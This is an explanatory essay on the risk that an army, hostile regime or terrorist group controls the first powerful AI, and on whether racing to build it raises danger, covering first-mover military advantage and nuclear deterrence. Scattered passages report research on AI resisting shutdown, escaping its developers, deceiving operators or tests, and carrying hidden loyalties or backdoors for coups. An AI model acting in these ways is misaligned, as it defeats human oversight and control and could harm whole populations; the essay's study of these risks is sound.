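# Military, Hostile-State or Terrorist Control of the First Powerful AI, and the Race to Build It

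## Who might control the first powerful AI, and why it matters

Researchers in AI safety and international relations ask who will control the first artificial intelligence (AI) powerful enough to shift the global balance of power. They fear that an army, a hostile regime or a terrorist group could use such a system to dominate or destroy others. They also fear a race to prevent this by building the system first. Governments and companies trying to beat rivals they distrust have a reason to skimp on safety work, which could lead to disaster even if nobody with bad intentions ever obtained the technology.

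People often treat three separate questions as one: who could get powerful AI first, what they could do with it, and whether racing to build it makes the outcome worse. Someone may think, for example, that a hostile state would certainly abuse a superhuman AI, and still think that racing is a poor way to prevent it.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Unlike a program that only plays chess, an AGI could also draft a treaty and find the fault in a missile's guidance code. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost every cognitive domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, describes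 it in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* as a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion humans.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, driven by AI systems that improve AI. One system might find a better way to train its successor, which might then design a faster chip for training the next. Rendall and colleagues note that this loop could run through software, chip quality and chip manufacturing capacity. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes AI companies' hope of building one AI as good as a human software engineer, running a million copies, and getting a decade's worth of progress overnight.

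The first holder is whoever controls the first AI powerful enough to shift the balance of power, whether they built, seized or stole it. The obvious candidate is the company that trains the system, but a ministry that seizes the company just before the system is finished would also count, as would a spy service that copies the finished system.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have brought world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In an online discussion opened by KatjaGrace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, one participant offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example, since a few hundred men overcame millions. Others replied that disease and local allies accounted for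 much of the Spanish success.

Misuse is when an AI does harm because its holder wants it to, as when a junta orders it to shut down a neighbour's hospitals and it complies. Loss of control is when the AI does harm because it no longer does what its holder wants, for example by continuing the attack after the junta orders it to stop. The AI needs no malice to do harm this way. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants.

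An AI race is a competition in which the competitors value being first enough to change how much safety work they do. A firm that drops a month of testing because its rival launches next week is racing in this sense, but two firms that compete on price and for customers while testing their systems as thoroughly as before are not.

### The argument as a chain of claims

The worry rests on six claims:

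1. Someone can build an AI powerful enough to shift the balance of power.
2. Being first brings a large advantage.
3. Some possible first holders would use the system to dominate or destroy.
4. Fear of such a first holder makes others hurry.
5. Hurry reduces safety work.
6. The risks of misuse and of loss of control therefore both rise.

Governments need only believe that being first brings a large advantage to start racing, and the race would reduce safety work just as surely if they were wrong.

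Expert opinion on whether anyone can build such a system has changed quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047; many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived. According to CBS News, nobody had achieved superintelligence by September 2026, but AI agents could already work autonomously and together, and a model that OpenAI was testing had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, calls AI capabilities "spiky" because OpenAI's internal models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, while AI systems still fell short in aspects of common sense. Turner put superintelligence perhaps 12 to 18 months away, and *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton,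 2026) reported in November that experts thought it might arrive as soon as 2027.

These forecasts are opinions, and researchers have no agreed threshold for AGI or superintelligence, as NDTV notes, so two forecasters who name the same year may expect different things. Sceptics also distinguish invention from power, because even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes an economy or an army.

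According to TIME, officials believe AGI would greatly speed up surveillance, weapons research and cyber attacks, and the first country to have it might find a way to take a rival's nuclear arsenal offline. Whether such a lead would be decisive, or would last, is disputed.

How much power a malicious first holder needs depends on what it wants. One argument on the EA Forum is that domination may require much more power than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack. A terrorist group bent on mass killing could therefore succeed with a weaker system than a regime would need to rule the world. The threat could also be domestic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer who urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely for superintelligence, feared that the technology could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues find this fear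 reasonable but answer that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. It therefore matters who within a country controls the AI. KatjaGrace similarly argued that even if the United States could have used its early monopoly on the atomic bomb to dominate the world, any small group involved would have found it hard to do so.

In American politics, fear of falling behind China has led to calls to speed up AI development by cutting regulation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best and, by DeepSeek's own figures, cost far less. TIME reports that within two months OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, was telling the White House that the American lead was narrowing and that the government must cut regulation. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that China would win if the United States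 held itself back with unnecessary rules.

China may not be racing to build superintelligence, though. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the degree of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, and they doubt that China's statements or conduct, at least in public, suggest it is trying to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from that story. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China. None of this is fully reassuring, because public conduct is weak evidence about secret programmes, and because China may feel forced to race if enough Americans insist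 that it already is.

Racing threatens safety because safety work takes time and people that a developer could use to make its system more capable. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a formal model of this trade-off in 2016. Rendall and colleagues add that a race leaves the world less time to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people mean to give it. They say a race also makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to do safety research together, and encourages secrecy, which limits public debate about the risks. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and say that officials who regard defeat as the worst outcome may accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

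Some advocates of racing, however, argue that it is compatible with safety. Aschenbrenner held that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment, which a country in a close race could not. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told TIME that he saw no contradiction between safety and vigorous efforts to win. Both positions hold only if the leading country is far enough ahead to slow down and wants to. Rendall and colleagues particularly doubt that the United States would want to. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks global AI dominance, but in their judgement it has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

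A race makes loss of control more likely because developers test and restrain their systems less. It also makes misuse more likely, though less directly. If care slows a project down, the least careful project has the best chance of finishing first, and its owner may also be the least scrupulous. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Loss of control could also lead to misuse. Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risks, imagines an AI that escapes its developers and sends copies of its source code, with engineering instructions, to governments that have little to lose, promising them world domination.

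Solving alignment would not remove both dangers, because an AI that reliably obeys whoever controls it would also obey a tyrant. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a post that CBS News quotes that if the companies succeed in controlling superintelligence, they will have created the most intense concentration of power in history, in the hands of very few people.

### Where the worry came from

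The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good, who began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) reproduces his best-known passage, in which he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, and his concern in this passage was the machine itself, not who might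 own it.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes Good at length, Vernor Vinge predicted that competition would keep progress going even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that the economic and military advantage of each advance was so compelling that banning it would only ensure that someone else made it first.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its modern form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that humanity's fate could depend on a superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, but that humans have the advantage of making the first move. He also explicitly defined the term "decisive strategic advantage", which can apply as easily to a government armed with an AI as to an AI acting alone.

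Officials later took up these ideas, at first in private. Sullivan told TIME that in 2022 he started a classified planning process across several departments to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. In 2023 leading experts signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program", referring to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb, to race to AGI.

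The word "race" then spread further than belief in AGI did. TIME found that President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention AGI, and Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, thought that most people in the administration considered an intelligence explosion unlikely. Yet Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, shows that he saw AI as a contest with a winner.

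### The race for AGI and the competition in military AI

Part of the confusion arises because "AI arms race" also has a more familiar meaning, which is the existing competition between armed forces to put AI into drones, targeting and surveillance. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in 2017, uses machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video. Specialists call such systems narrow AI because they work only in a specific domain.

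An army can lose battles to a rival with better targeting software, but that software does not design its own successor, and the army can respond with better software of its own the following year. People racing to build AGI believe that once one competitor succeeds, the others may never catch up. That belief makes the pressure to cut safety work unusually strong. The competitors are also different, because commercial companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, are paying for the huge data centres in which they hope to create AGI.

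Rendall and colleagues complain that scholars of international relations have written overwhelmingly about narrow AI, and findings about drones do not automatically apply to a system that could outthink its operators. Still, the competition over narrow military AI and the race for AGI intensify each other. A race for AGI would probably speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and might tempt a weaker nuclear power to hand launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Armed forces can also buy from or take over the companies that pursue AGI, so a military could be the first to control AGI without having run its own project.

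## Whether the first holder would gain lasting military dominance

The fear of a malicious first holder and the case for racing to stop one both assume that being first brings a large and lasting advantage. People who make this claim have different sizes of advantage in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which requires enough of a lead for "complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* compares this with the phrase "robust military superiority", used by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. A state could be militarily superior to everyone else and still not dare to invade a country that can destroy its cities, so evidence for Amodei's claim is not necessarily evidence for Bostrom's.

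### The case for dominance

According to one reader's summary of his chapter on the subject, Bostrom thought that a machine that reached strong superintelligence only months before any other might have time to deal with potential rivals and establish a "singleton", a single power with nobody left to challenge it. A state that controlled such a machine would have the same head start.

Aschenbrenner makes the military case in more detail in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, much smarter than the best humans, inventing weapons day and night. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft destroyed Iraq's army, then the world's fourth largest, in a ground war of 100 hours. Iraq lost more than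 3,000 tanks, compared with the coalition's 31. Aschenbrenner puts the gap between the two sides' technology at 20 to 30 years and thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks a lead of only months might be enough.

These figures depend on how much AI speeds up research. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is at least ten times the normal pace. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for technology in general. Rendall and colleagues also report that more than half of the experts in the 2023 survey thought there was at least a 50% chance of a more than tenfold speed-up within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

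If one state advances at ten times the normal pace while its rival keeps to the normal pace, the gap between them widens by nine years every year. The leader needs a little over two years to open a 20-year gap and more than three years to open a 30-year gap. To do so in six months, it would have to advance 41 times as fast as normal for the 20-year gap and 61 times as fast for the 30-year gap.

The Gulf War supports only part of Aschenbrenner's claim. It shows that a technological lead of a few decades can be enough to rout a large army in open desert. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's soldiers had trained with their equipment for years. A state that made decades of technological progress in two years would have had little time to train its forces on the new weapons before sending them to war.

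### A lead that compounds

The first route to dominance is an intelligence explosion inside the leader's AI companies. Aschenbrenner expects it to turn AGI into superintelligence in about a year, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. A rival on exactly the same path six months later would stay six months behind, but the gap in ability would grow as progress accelerated.

An early lead would produce lasting dominance only if progress kept accelerating, rivals had no shortcut to catching up, and the leader kept control of its own systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt all three. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. They cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who argue that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier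 harder than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to ordinary customers, a technique called distillation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that better algorithms might avoid these diminishing returns, though nobody knows whether gains from algorithms would diminish too. They also argue that a very fast intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely. If the leader lost control of its AI, no state would have the advantage, however far ahead the AI was.

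### Cyberattack and new weapons

Cyberattacks would probably give the first holder its earliest military advantage, because software does not have to be manufactured. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be able to shut down ordinary armed forces by hacking. The attackers would have to break into the systems those forces depend on, stay ahead of the people repairing them, and exploit the disruption before it ended.

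Political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone could reliably disable a nuclear power's nuclear communications. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he notes that states must already keep their nuclear systems largely disconnected from outside networks, and could do so much more rigorously. Where commanders have to use radio, he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. Any disruption would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government. Sabotaging the weapons, as the Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, might have longer effects, but the victim could eventually rebuild.

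Fearon concedes that a state would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a time, if it could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling an enemy's command systems, but he does not know whether this is realistic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even wars involving the leading cyber powers have seen few very damaging cyberattacks. The hackers in those wars were human, however, so this record is weak evidence about what superhuman ones could do.

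New weapons would take longer. Aschenbrenner mentions swarms of autonomous drones, new biological weapons, and weapons of mass destruction a thousand times more destructive than existing ones. To dominate with them, the leader would have to produce them in quantity before its rival copied them or found a way to counter them. The weapons would also have to do more than kill, since a state has to occupy a territory to rule it.

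Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that states could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has progressed too slowly to make a sudden large increase in their numbers likely. Fearon expects more modest gains. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold off Russia, and he thinks the first army to use AGI well might make similar gains against a country without nuclear weapons. He guesses that defenders will benefit more once several armies have AGI, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them.

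### Disarming a nuclear power

A nuclear state has a secure second strike if, after any attack, it would still have enough weapons to destroy the attacker's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could end this security. Better sensors and analysis could locate road-mobile missile launchers and even the quietest current submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border undetected to sabotage the rest.

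The attacker would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at about the same time, before anyone could launch. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. Fearon points out that the real odds would be harder to estimate, because the attack would need thousands of untried steps to go right and nobody could rehearse it on the real target.

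The defender could make the attack harder still. Fearon suggests keeping bombers in the air, hiding spare weapons in deep caches and deploying many decoys. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not follow. A commander who tossed a coin in private to choose a submarine's route would defeat any prediction made before the toss. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining readings from so many sensors may be too large a computation for any computer, even a quantum one.

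A state that could not find an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch would have to shoot down the missiles. Aschenbrenner envisages robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99%. That is an excellent result against conventional warheads, but at the same rate three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through, and they could destroy three cities. A state would need a nearly perfect defence to be safe enough to attack a nuclear power.

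The first holder would also have to stop nuclear weapons that do not arrive on ordinary missiles. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit, which can both change course unpredictably. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, or release nuclear-armed underwater drones near a port. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Such countermeasures are much cheaper than the sensors and interceptors needed to stop them.

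Much of the disagreement is about timing. Aschenbrenner writes about what superintelligence could do to today's submarines, while Fearon writes about a rival that has had time to respond, so both could be right. A few countermeasures need little invention. Russia, for example, is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Others would take years to build, and Fearon admits that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. A nuclear state is most exposed if it has not prepared and a rival's AI improves suddenly.

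### Outgrowing everyone else

Aschenbrenner's last route to dominance is economic growth. If robots can do every job, including building more robots, he thinks the economy could grow by tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy would be almost 14 times its original size after a decade, while at 3% it would be about a third larger. The leader could then build more drones, ships and interceptors than its rival.

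Growth would bring lasting dominance only if the leader overcame shortages of materials and energy, kept its rival from automating in the same way, and turned its wealth into power over that rival. RAND, an American policy research institute, has published a framework for judging when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting one. RAND warns against both overreacting to a lead that will soon fade and missing the conditions that would make a lead permanent.

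There is some historical support for this route. OpenAI's *International security* argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, the marine chronometer was a tool for merchant shipping, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had previously been safe from them, because it let sailors calculate longitude precisely.

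Fearon answers that since 1945 wealth has not been enough to conquer a nuclear state. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and it has kept them despite American superiority.

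*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the mechanisms by which the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. It therefore does not assume that AGI brings dominance.

### How far nuclear weapons protect

Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win because it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un, for instance, probably cares more about staying in power than the United States cares about removing him.

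This argument applies only to the few countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally. A first holder might still be able to conquer its non-nuclear neighbours, though this would fall well short of world domination. Fearon also thinks AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which would be a danger even if no state gained dominance. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise expects AGI to bring military advantages, but thinks people easily overstate both these advantages and the importance of moving first.

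Fearon's argument also depends on superintelligence having limits. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers who control nuclear weapons. He argues that if people may attribute any power to AGI that physics allows, they cannot usefully discuss policy. He also argues that racing to build such an AI would not make sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with its powers.

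Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They liken people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it does not show how deterrence would fail.

### How long a lead would last

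Even a leader that could dominate its rival would need time to do so. The most obvious way for a rival to shorten the lead is to copy the leader's AI model by stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a security scale where level 5 means a company can fend off the most determined operations of well-resourced states. They think no quick fix could raise the companies to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

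Aschenbrenner agrees about the weakness. He expected American algorithms to give the same advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but thought China could steal them, or the finished weights, unless the companies improved their security very soon. His forecast of a comfortable lead therefore depends on the companies making the security improvements he is urging. A thief would not always catch up, though, because it would also need the skill to use and improve the model and enough chips to run it. A rival that could not steal the system might instead sabotage or bomb the data centres, which raises separate questions about preventive attack.

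Procurement and production cause further delay. In Fearon's example, an AGI designs a brilliant drone swarm, but people still have to build the factories, train the units and settle thousands of small decisions on which different parts of the organisation disagree. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief notes that the US military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model. It argues that the advantage may go to the country that fields AI fastest across its forces, regardless of which country has the best model.

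If both sides take two years to turn a design into a weapon in service, a side that starts six months ahead still gets its weapon six months earlier, so the delay alone does not shorten its lead. But the delay gives the rival two years to steal the design or prepare a defence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple payoff table to show how these doubts affect the decision to race. They start with the usual case for racing, in which a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the danger of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because winning may not bring dominance.

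After these changes, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival is racing. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, and the first result depends on racing alone and mutual restraint both being worth 3. If racing alone were worth even slightly more, each side would again have a reason to race whatever the other did.

### A six-month lead worked through

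Suppose two states have equally advanced armed forces and one builds AGI six months before the other. In the slow case, AGI doubles the pace of military research and raises economic growth from 3% to 6% a year. In the fast case, it makes military research ten times as fast and raises growth to 30% a year. The rival continues at the old pace until it has AGI too. These rates are illustrative assumptions, and the last two rows are judgements about what six months would allow.

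| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Military research gap after six months | Half a year | Four and a half years |
| Economic gap after six months | About 1.5% | About 12% |
| What the leader could be using | Better planning and intelligence software, if it waives normal certification | The same software, powerful new cyber tools, better targeting for existing weapons and a few prototypes |
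| What it would probably still lack | New weapons of any kind in quantity | A fleet of new weapons, a worldwide submarine-hunting network and a national missile shield |

In the slow case, the leader gains an advantage that its rival might hardly notice. In the fast case, the leader's designs are years ahead, but it would still have to build weapons from them before it could use them to sink submarines. Its usable advantage is mostly in software, so to gain dominance it would have to disarm its rival with a cyberattack and then use ordinary forces before the rival recovered. That might work against a country without nuclear weapons, but against a nuclear power the leader would be gambling on tools that nobody had tried in war.

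The fast case is more dangerous under Aschenbrenner's forecast if the acceleration continues. If superintelligence arrives a year after AGI, the leader gets it in month 12 and a rival six months behind gets it in month 18, so the leader is its only owner for six months. Aschenbrenner thinks hacking, small drone swarms or biological weapons might be enough for military dominance in that period. The leader would have to decide quickly whether to use its advantage before it disappeared.

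The leading state would also have to decide how much of its lead to use on safety. Aschenbrenner himself suggests a delay of perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, which would use up all of a six-month lead.

### When leaders wrongly expect dominance

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that deterrence depends more on what decision-makers believe than on the technology's actual effects. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might launch a preventive attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see a serious danger to American security in an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage.

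The military balance would be hard to assess. Rendall and colleagues note that inspectors can count missiles but cannot easily measure AI capability, and that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already hacked its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, and unfounded fears of a first strike could make them quicker to fire.

Some countermeasures that preserve deterrence would themselves be dangerous. A state afraid of losing its missiles might hide nuclear devices in foreign cities, where thieves could find them. To stop an enemy from hijacking its missiles, it might also program them to need no contact after launch, but then it could not call them back after a false alarm.

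The leader could be mistaken too. Its AI might forecast that a disarming strike would succeed, but Fearon points out that people would find it very hard to tell whether the forecast was accurate, because they have no real nuclear wars to test it against. If the leader trusted a wrong forecast and attacked, the enemy's surviving missiles would hit the leader's cities.

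## How the danger differs between an army, a regime and a terrorist group

Whether a first holder would attack because of such a forecast depends partly on who it is. Armies, regimes and terrorist groups would acquire a powerful AI in different ways, want different things from it and fear different consequences. Some could also control it much better than others. The table gives rough judgements about a typical case of each.

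| | Armed force | Regime or ruling faction | Terrorist group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest way to get the system | Requisition or purchase from a company | Requisition at home or theft abroad | Theft, or a download after others already have such systems |
| Main aim | Defeating rival states | Staying in power, then extending it | Forcing political change, or mass killing |
| Main restraint | Civilian orders, testing rules and enemy retaliation | Foreign retaliation, and its need for people who will obey | Lack of money, skill and time |
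| Ability to keep control | Fairly good with ordinary weapons, unproven with AI | Good against outsiders, weaker against insiders and the AI | Poor |

The categories overlap, since a junta is both an army and a regime, and some regimes arm terrorist groups.

### Armed forces

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, observe that militaries have seldom paid for fundamental science but have been quick to take over promising research and speed it up, as they did with nuclear weapons, rockets and computers in the 1940s. They think that if the military value of advanced AI became clear, government agencies might seize civilian research, as happened at the start of the Manhattan Project. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, imagines a 2027 in which the US government uses emergency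 powers to take control of OpenAI and China reaches AGI through theft and reverse-engineering.

Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that a defence project would probably develop faster than its competitors. An AI that rebelled against its makers early on would have to fight them, escape and improve itself at the same time. It would need to be small, agile and alert to the outside world to escape, but improving itself would require a larger program and long periods of inward work. An AI that cooperated with its owners would avoid these problems, and the owners could help if it got stuck while rewriting itself. Owners who wanted to help their AI gain power in the outside world would have the greatest advantage, and Turchin and Denkenberger think those owners would most likely be soldiers.

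Turchin and Denkenberger's argument is weakest where it moves from cooperative owners to military ones, because a company also helps its AI improve and has every reason to restart it after a crash. They themselves describe the commercial sector as the most innovative in AI design, and they give no data on how quickly defence projects progress. Their argument gives more support to the claim that an army would take over a leading project than to the claim that it would build one.

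Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI to turn to military means even if nobody designed it for war. They start from Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any goal gives an advanced AI reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. If the goal covers the whole Earth or has no end date, somebody can always get in the way. The AI's makers could switch it off, or a state, a rival research team or another AI could interfere. To be safe from them, the AI needs ways to kill its opponents or change their will without negotiating, which is roughly how Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation. This applies to a benevolent AI too. To protect everyone from dangerous AIs, it has to be able to reach everyone, including people in countries that refuse its protection.

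An AI with limited goals and no serious rivals would have much less reason to arm itself. Turchin and Denkenberger also cite a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which rational agents trade and cooperate as long as they gain more that way than by force. A rival that can defend itself, for example with nuclear weapons, might therefore be more useful to trade with than to attack. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI facing several rivals might have to adopt military goals until it won or lost, much as civilians put on uniforms in wartime.

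Turchin and Denkenberger expect these goals to distort the AI's values. People and organisations tend to solve problems with the tools they already have, and an AI that was better at violence than at negotiation would probably choose violence. It might also never disarm, because it could always imagine another enemy. They compare this with the Soviet Union, which spent enormous sums on its armed forces instead of on the workers it claimed to serve. Preparing for war can crowd out a government's original aims, but an AI's training might not have the same effect.

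A military AI also needs a definition of the enemy. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that if each side in a war programmed its AI to kill everyone outside its own alliance, the two systems together would be trying to kill everybody, even though each was following its orders.

An army's AI could cause a catastrophe without improving itself. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a planning system that advises its commanders to strike first or lose forever, and a warning system whose false alarms are harder to recognise than those of older equipment. They suggest autonomous weapons, which attract most of the protest, may be the safest part of military AI.

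Secrecy would make such faults harder to find. Announcing an attempt to build a system that could take over the world might provoke a cyberattack or even a nuclear strike, so the project's leaders would have a reason to hide it. Turchin and Denkenberger think secrecy could either help or harm safety. It might keep the system away from thieves, but it would also prevent independent scientists, courts and journalists from checking the army's work, and legislators might not know the project existed.

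The main reply is that armed forces have strong traditions of testing weapons before using them, guarding them, and restricting who may fire them. The US military can take a year or more to certify an AI vendor, which suggests that armed forces can also be slow to trust a new product. In a democracy, they also answer to elected civilians. These safeguards should make it harder for a rogue officer to misuse the system, and a commercial company hurrying to launch a product may not have them.

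They are less reassuring about loss of control. Zweibelson notes that a nuclear weapon does only what its designers built it to do, while an AGI might change its goals or deceive its operators. Engineers can be fairly confident that a missile will work if others of the same design passed their tests, but an AI that recognised a test might behave well only until it was over. Armies can also drop their own precautions. Yampolskiy (2015) observes in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* that it isn't technically necessary for a human to approve each drone strike, so armed forces could remove that step at any time.

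### Regimes and seizures of power from within

A government can order companies on its own territory to hand over their systems. If it has no leading AI companies, it has to steal from a country that does. States are the best equipped to do this because they have large budgets, knowledge of software flaws that nobody else has found, and teams that can sustain an attack on a well-defended target. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) adds that these resources are finite, and that states may not want to use up a valuable flaw on a low-priority target.

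A hostile regime's foreign aims might resemble those of an army. In *Singularity Race*, a master's thesis for the US Army's staff college, Hopkins (2022) writes that an adversary with a superintelligence would aim to preserve the system and whoever controlled it, stop or damage other superintelligences, weaken the great powers, and make its own system more intelligent. Hopkins compares superintelligence with five earlier military revolutions, in which the first adopters sometimes gained prominence only until others copied them. A regime that expected its rivals to catch up in the same way would have a reason to attack their AI projects early.

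At home, the regime would want to stay in power. Dictators have always needed informers to report their neighbours, clerks to keep files, and soldiers willing to fire on crowds. When the Petrograd garrison joined the demonstrators in February 1917, the Tsar lost his capital and then his throne. A sufficiently capable AI could read everyone's messages, identify the organisers of a protest and direct machines to arrest them. It would not sympathise with the crowd, and it could serve one ruler after another, so the permanent totalitarian rule that Aschenbrenner fears could become possible.

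The repression might extend beyond one country's borders. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered possible futures up to 2030. It foresees very rapid economic growth and a "risk of global tyranny" if one actor has the only superintelligence and can control it. This is not a forecast, because the workshop chose its scenarios to expose neglected dangers.

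Like dictators, people who want to overthrow a government need enough soldiers and officials to go along with them. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger that AI could remove this need. A handful of people with exclusive control of a powerful AI might be able to plan a coup, spread propaganda and operate weapons without recruiting anyone who could betray them.

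The plotters might not need open control. An AI with a secret loyalty would work for one person or group while appearing to serve its official owner. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish this from a simpler backdoor, which makes an AI misbehave only when it encounters a particular trigger. An AI with a sophisticated secret loyalty would decide for itself when to act, without needing a trigger. It would also adapt to avoid detection and keep pursuing its hidden master's interests in new situations.

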